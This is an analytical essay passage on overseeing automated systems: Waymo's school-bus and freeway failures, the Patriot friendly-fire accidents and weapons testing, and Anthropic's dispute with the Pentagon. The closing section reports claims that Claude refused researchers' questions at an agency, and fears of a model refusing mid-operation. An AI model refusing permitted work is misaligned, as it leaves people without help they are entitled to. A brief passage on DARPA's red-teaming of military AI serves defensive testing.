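Austin ISD's next letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five had come after Waymo's reply. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In the letter, dated 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

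The district's police chief said Waymo "respectfully declined" because it disagreed with the district about the risk (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Waymo gave no public reason, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. On 24 November, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to. Topka did not order it to stop, and the cars kept running.

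In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Waymo cars then passed three more buses that month and another on 12 January 2026, which brought the district's count to 24. Atlanta's schools, which had recorded six passes, also asked Waymo not to offer rides at school pick-up and drop-off times, according to Education Week (2026). On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own investigation.

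### Several causes and one update

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December, explains the fault. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the road. The priority rule had caused no such trouble before, so the fault came from the interaction between that rule and the new prediction method. OpenAI similarly blamed a combination of changes for GPT-4o's flattery.

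Waymo installed the correction between 5 and 17 November. When it promised the district an update in its letter of 5 November, most cars may not yet have had it. This also weakens the district's complaint of 20 November, since cars still running the old software may have made some or all of the five later passes. The passes in December and January are much better evidence that the update was not enough.

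One likely reason is that the cars failed in more than one way. The filing describes cars that slowed or stopped and then set off too early, but the district's transport director said some did not stop at all. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it described, while Austin had recorded 19 passes by the time of its second letter.

The January case had yet another cause, so correcting the priority rule could not have prevented it. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three other cars then went past. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on.

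Waymo said in January that its performance had improved materially. The district's numbers fit that claim but don't prove it. The district's count of passes rose by five in the eight weeks after the letter of 20 November, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 before. But schools were closed for part of that time. If they were open for six of the eight weeks, which is a guess, the old rate would have produced about nine passes. Even with no improvement, there would be five or fewer about one time in nine.

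NHTSA was not satisfied either, and in November 2026 it opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The rate of incidents could still have fallen a long way, because the old software had been in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA had up to a year to collect incidents after the update. Outsiders can't work out the rate, since NHTSA treats the total as confidential in its summary, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on a small website.

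The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. If Austin's cameras and police have kept working as before, this is strong evidence of improvement, because at the old rate Waymo would have received dozens of citations by November. It would also mean that Waymo took about half a year to solve a problem it first noticed in September.

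### Waymo approves its own software

Waymo builds the software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service. It is both developer and deployer, so no separate deployer, such as a hospital or employer, has to approve a new version before it goes into use.

The company described its approval process in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The guiding principle is to avoid unreasonable risk. Before Waymo deploys its system in a new setting, it must conclude in a readiness review that the system is ready. Afterwards, it monitors whether the cars meet the metrics on which it based the approval, and it promises to act quickly if a safety problem emerges.

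According to the recall filing, monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, three days before the first of the related citations. In October engineers investigated a rising rate of such events, found the fault and wrote a correction. On 30 October an internal Field Safety Committee decided to install it outside the normal release schedule. That was one day after the district's first letter, but the engineers had already written the correction, so the letter may have made no difference.

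Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the correction of the last car. Nothing in the filing indicates that Waymo considered going back to the previous version, whereas OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o within days. An older version of Waymo's software might have had worse faults, but the district had no way to judge that.

On 2 December, a second internal body, the Safety Board, decided to conduct a recall. Every car already had the correction by then, so the recall put the fault on public record without taking any cars off the road.

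Before deciding, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the United Nations and European Union rules it examined also take human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. It warns that without a clear definition of safety, it is unclear how an assessor should treat anything beyond net accident statistics. Illegal passes are an example, because Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and these events therefore add nothing to its crash rate.

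Austin's human drivers set a low standard, with more than 7,000 citations from the district's police in the same period as Waymo's 24. Waymo did at least as well as the average driver only if its cars made up at least one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share. The police prefer to compare Waymo with the people cited in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not get a second citation. That is a little unfair to Waymo, which owns a whole fleet, but one software correction can reach every car, whereas a fine affects only one driver.

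### Who could see the failure

A passenger in the back seat can easily miss this kind of failure because she may be looking at her phone or may not know the law. Even if she sees the bus, the car may have stopped before moving off, which feels like careful driving. Often there is no passenger. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an article by a campaigner for public transport, reports that Waymo's cars drove 121 million miles in California over 18 months, nearly half of them empty. The car in the January incident was also empty.

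The failure was much easier to see from outside. The bus cameras showed the lights, the stop arm and the car, and seven of at least 22 recordings also showed children, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. The district knew whose software was responsible, whereas the victim of a cyberattack seldom learns which AI model the attacker used.

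Waymo also had recordings, but it and the district described the events differently. The company said its cars "proceeded cautiously when no individuals were in the path of the vehicle", according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The district wrote that a student was still in the road. Both may be right, because a student can be out of the car's path before reaching the kerb. But the law makes drivers wait because children do turn back, perhaps for something they have dropped.

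The remote assistant in Michigan was the only person who could directly influence what the car did, and seems to have misjudged what the bus was doing. The people in Austin who could have answered correctly had no connection to the car. They could issue citations, but at $300 each, 24 citations come to $7,200, a trivial sum for a company that provides more than half a million rides a week.

### What happened in California

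San Francisco had faced a similar problem earlier. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, although the fire department had reported driverless cars obstructing its crews. That October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The suspension showed that a state authority could take a fleet off the road, but it didn't prove the firefighters right, since the crash was a different kind of failure.

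Waymo's cars kept causing obstructions. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 of them got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, KQED reports. The city's mayor, who supports the industry, wrote to the state that regulating for typical conditions was no longer enough. He also backed a bill in Congress on how driverless cars behave around emergency crews, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

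On 14 August the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state, although San Diego's public transport board had voted to oppose expansion without local oversight. The city council then asked the state for local control over driverless cars, according to Mass Transit's *Should the San Diego airport ban robotaxis?*, but the request is not binding.

The DMV acted much faster in November. On November 5, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company shows it has corrected the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Rules adopted in April had given the DMV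 the power to impose such targeted restrictions, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

As in Austin, Waymo had already tried a fix. After seven of its cars entered closed freeway lanes in May, the company paused freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and returned to freeways in July with new software. This time, an authority that could see the fix had failed also had the power to act. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in other states as well. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

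The freeway ban is also similar in form to what Austin had requested. It keeps the taxis running except in the situation they handle badly. Waymo has accepted such limits when it chose them. After a fault involving flooded roads, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to an NHTSA recall notice. Austin's request would have restricted service more, since it covered over eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours.

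### Would a local power to suspend make people safer?

Waymo's best argument against local vetoes is its crash record. In late 2025 the company claimed that over 96 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury and 80% fewer causing any injury than human drivers over the same distance, according to 10News' *Waymo coming to San Diego in 2026 gets mixed reactions*.

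These are the company's figures, and the result depends on which human drivers it chooses for comparison. Drivers on fast rural roads, for example, would be a poor match for city taxis. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes an independent analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The analysis doesn't establish how Waymo compares with human drivers. Waymo also drove most of the 96 million miles before it offered freeway rides, so the total is little evidence of how safely its cars handle construction zones on freeways.

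Suppose the 91% is right. Keeping Waymo off the road in school hours could then cause injuries, because some of its passengers would travel with human drivers instead. Assume that human drivers have one serious-injury crash per 5 million miles and that the suspension moves 1 million miles a year to them (both numbers are invented). It would cause about $0.2 \times 0.91 = 0.18$ extra serious-injury crashes a year. At 1.5 illegal passes a week over 36 school weeks, it would also prevent 54 passes. The two effects balance if the chance that a pass seriously injures a child is

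$q^* = \dfrac{0.18}{54} \approx \dfrac{1}{300}$

If the danger is greater than that, the suspension prevents more serious injuries than it causes. At the later rate of 0.6 passes a week, the danger would have to exceed about 1 in 120 for this to be true, and once the passes have stopped there is no case for a suspension.

Nobody knows the true chance that a pass will cause a serious injury. No one was injured in Austin, but even if the chance were 1 in 300, there would be a 92% chance of seeing no serious injury in 24 passes. Waymo may have been right that its cars made Austin safer overall, but the same numbers could support the district, especially if it gives more weight to a child at a bus stop than to an adult who chose to take a taxi.

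A local veto would also affect people who rely on the service. Jessie Wolinsky, a blind woman in San Francisco who has taken 644 Waymo rides, says in the Los Angeles Times' *'I feel safer around a Waymo.'* (2026) that the cars give her independence and protect her from harassment by drivers. Some people who share the road with the cars also support Waymo's expansion, including the head of the California Bicycle Coalition.

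Local politicians may also have motives other than safety. San Diego's resolution reportedly aimed to protect the jobs of taxi and ride-hailing drivers as well as public safety. One economist quoted in Mass Transit thinks protecting jobs is the only reason to ban driverless cars from the city's airport. A council with an unlimited veto could present an economic objection as a safety concern, and the company would find it hard to prove otherwise.

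A narrower power would avoid much of this. A school district with recordings of repeated violations could restrict the cars for, say, 30 days, only on the streets and at the times its buses stop. The state regulator could lift the restriction early if the company showed that it had fixed the fault, or extend it if not. Waymo can already change where its cars go by updating their maps, so this would disrupt its service far less than losing eight hours a day. The district would have to tell the company where and when its buses stop, which some parents might dislike, and late buses would still make some stops outside the restricted times.

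This power would be little use to a district without cameras. Austin has recordings because the district wanted to fine human drivers. California already requires Waymo to report where and for how long its cars stop away from the kerb, but the company redacts this from the public version as confidential, according to Hatlestad. A permit could instead require Waymo to report every suspected school bus violation to the district within a few days. Waymo's own monitoring had found the first violation before Austin started looking.

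## The Patriot missile and military AI: testing by the people who will use it

Unlike Austin's school district, which could see Waymo's cars fail but could not stop them, the crew of a Patriot missile battery can stop the weapon but may not be able to tell when it is wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen on board.

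Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army has used since the 1980s to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its software labeled each object on the radar using rules that engineers had written about flight paths and other characteristics. This is an older kind of automation than today's chatbots or driverless cars, which learn from data. The case is still relevant to newer systems because the accidents had a lot to do with how much people trusted the software.

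### What the crews could see and stop

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

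Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to misidentify. Yet the mode gave the crew few ways to influence a decision other than stopping it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Military aircraft use identification friend or foe (IFF) to show that they are friendly, by answering a coded radio signal. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the IFF signal, got no answer and fired, as their rules of engagement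 allowed.

The crew could have held fire, and the software would then probably have relabelled the aircraft as its path changed. But they had little information besides the label. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a wider picture of nearby air traffic. The British inquiry says they had about a minute to decide, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says they had less than ten seconds.

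After this accident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a launch. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor then searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

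Other crews had seen false tracks too. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, as saying that operators saw incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. The Register (2004) includes an account of a Raytheon technician bursting in on a crew and shouting at them not to fire. If the account is accurate, the developer's technician recognised a mistake that the crew had missed.

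Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Clinicians can similarly be blamed for a tool they did not design.

### Had earlier tests found the fault?

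According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's mistakes but never tested whether they could. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, pointed to a different known weakness, the poor performance of IFF in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Its public summary also criticises the largely automatic operation and the training of operators to trust the software, but it doesn't mention earlier test reports of misclassified aircraft.

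The two accounts are compatible, since working IFF would have protected the Tornado from the misclassification. But the panel's full report and the Army's inquiries are classified, so outsiders can't check how clearly testers had reported the fault. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, which gives him some reason to present the accidents as predictable. Yet he also criticizes his own profession, writing that similar problems had begun to appear in earlier test results and that the Army's human-factors specialists did not raise the alarm.

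The Defense Science Board thought that trusting the software was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the conditions in Iraq. There, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would give about four false warnings alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be false. In an attack with 900 missiles, the same four errors would make up fewer than one in 200 warnings.

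Distrusting Patriot was also risky. It stopped at least eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or deaths. After the second accident, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Luckily, no more missiles came, but Hawley thinks this rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask before a ballistic missile arrives.

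The Army later changed the software and tested it with soldiers. According to Hawley, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still far too common in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. The request to release the software still included the usual assurances that all was well and took little account of these findings. Testing with future users had exposed the problem but did not give those users a say in the release.

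### How American law uses soldiers as testers

US law requires *operational testing* of major weapons, which means field tests under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. POGO, a campaign group that investigates government waste, explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that these tests are meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications.

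For major programmes, the law also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the test except in roles they would have in combat, such as maintaining the equipment. Otherwise an engineer could explain confusing displays to the crew, and the test would not show how well the crew can use the weapon without that help.

An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees this work. Congress created it in 1983 after failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The director must approve the plan for a major operational test. Before full production, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable.

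The director can therefore block a poor test plan, but a senior acquisition official decides whether a weapon goes into full production and may approve it despite a critical report. The soldiers who took part in the tests supply evidence but have no vote. The director has one advantage over the outside assessors at OpenAI, because the report goes to Congress, which controls the money.

### The cuts of 2025

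On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He considered some of its work redundant and said it slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

The size of the cut depends on which posts one counts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists authorised civilian posts that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Senator Warren's office gives 126 civilian posts before the cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees and says 15 service members would work alongside the remaining 30 civilians.

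The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons, according to GAO. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

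In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the Pentagon's roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier", a route meant to deliver prototypes and equipment quickly. Staff worry that the armed services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

Nobody has yet traced a weapon failure to the cuts. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, and former officials told Defense One that it might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But the effects would probably take years to appear, because a fault missed by less thorough testing may only show up in combat.

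Congress has since required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. On 30 July 2026 the director restricted public access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports, arguing that adversaries could use AI to piece together weaknesses from them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That risk may be real, but the reports were also one of the main ways the public could learn which weapons had failed their tests.

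### Approving an autonomous weapon

Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action go through an additional review, which the Pentagon set out in Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the 2023 text, the Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. The Pentagon's head of research must also approve it at the first review, and its head of acquisition at the second.

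The review requires senior officials to sign off, but it has exceptions. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably be exempt, so the review would not necessarily cover a system like the one that caused the accidents of 2003. Exempt weapons still have to go through realistic testing.

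Hawley, who wrote before the 2023 revision, doubts that such requirements achieve much by themselves. Air defence systems had long been required to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, developers and commanders said they met the requirement even when human control meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If he is right, officials who approve a weapon because it has a human supervisor need evidence that the supervisor can catch its mistakes.

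Red teams can supply another kind of evidence. In 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, launched a programme called SABER to build a model red team for military AI. The team is meant to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft under operational conditions. Its methods include hacking, electronic jamming, physical tricks and inputs designed to fool the AI.

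Such a team needs experts in both machine learning failures and warfare. A computer scientist may find a pattern that hides a tank from a drone's camera, while a soldier can say whether anyone could paint it on a tank and keep it clean in the mud. But SABER is a research programme and doesn't approve weapons. A red team also looks mainly for what an enemy could do, and no enemy was involved in the Patriot accidents. Finding the kind of fault that caused them requires tests with ordinary crews doing their usual work.

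### What experienced users find, and what they miss

Soldiers are good at finding mismatches between a system and the conditions they have to use it in. They know that equipment arrives late, that radio links drop and that an officer may say "ready" when he means "get ready". Hawley reports that later Patriot tests still produced incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. A developer who tests only the planned sequence is likely to miss such incidents.

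But users often find such problems too late. Hawley complains that most serious testing happens when development is nearly finished and little time or money is left for redesign. Ding (2024), an article on military accidents, likewise argues that the way the military developed these systems set their users up to fail. Testing by soldiers would be more useful if they tried early prototypes, when their objections could still change the design.

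Rare faults are much harder for users to find. If software mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000, a test with 500 friendly flights has about a 5% chance of revealing the fault. A war with 41,000 sorties would produce about four cases. Developers can run far more simulated flights than any group of soldiers could watch, although a simulation contains only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

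Another problem is that people who have watched a system work correctly for months tend to stop checking it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Training does not remove the tendency to stop checking; *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives pilots as an example.

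Experience can even weaken the skills people need to supervise a machine. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air, including aircraft such as the Tornado, had atrophied.

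The most difficult faults look like normal operation. A false track has the same symbol as a true one, so an experienced operator may respond to it quickly and confidently. Asking the crew afterwards doesn't help much. Hawley criticises Army testers for relying on questionnaires, because operators who are new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know".

A better test would introduce faults deliberately. In a simulator, testers could show crews 40 friendly aircraft marked as missiles, mixed in with real threats, and count how many of the friendly aircraft they shoot down. If the crews caught half of the errors, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. This would test the assumption, which the Army never checked, that operators would compensate for the software's mistakes. The result would probably be too favourable, because crews in a test expect something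 to go wrong. The developer would still have to estimate how often the software makes such mistakes, which would take many more flights.

### May a developer refuse a lawful use?

The Patriot case was about whether soldiers could stop a machine that its developer and the Army had approved. In Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, the objection came from the developer, which would not accept some of the ways the military wanted to use its model.

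Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

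Negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation went further than declining to buy from Anthropic, because it also let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The Pentagon argues partly that elected politicians, not a private company, should decide, because politicians make the law and answer for military operations. The department also worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also claimed that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation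 Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and that the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

Anthropic's two restrictions need different defences. Whether a model is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, and the developer has test results that a buyer may lack. Soldiers might have been better off in 2003 if somebody who knew Patriot's weaknesses had refused to let them run it in automatic mode. But a developer has no special expertise on how much surveillance a society should accept. Its case for restricting surveillance rests on a supplier's freedom to choose what it helps with, and on the interests of the people under surveillance, who take no part in the negotiations.

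The Pentagon can answer that the law already protects those people and that its own rules, in Directive 3000.09, cover autonomous weapons. That is reasonable as long as the rules stay in place, but the directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite or waive it. A contract term would have bound the department more firmly, which may be why each side cared so much about the wording.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one unlawful because the law behind it concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent,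 according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

The Washington court asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable under the law, and deferred to the government on national security. It did not rule on whether Anthropic's limits were wise. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the California injunction remains in force, but the second designation still lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products. Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling by mid-November.

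For now, an American developer can refuse a use that the military considers lawful, but it may lose its other Pentagon business for doing so. The majority's reading could also reach other suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the military thinks it needs. A developer that expects to lose business may keep quiet about a use it considers unsafe, and the military would then not get a warning from the people who know the model best.

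The fear that a model will refuse a request mid-operation is easier to address than the dispute over who decides. The contract could list the uses the developer excludes and require notice before the developer changes the military's version. Soldiers could then test the model on realistic missions and record every refusal. If it refused something they needed, the Pentagon could negotiate or buy another model before lives depended on it.
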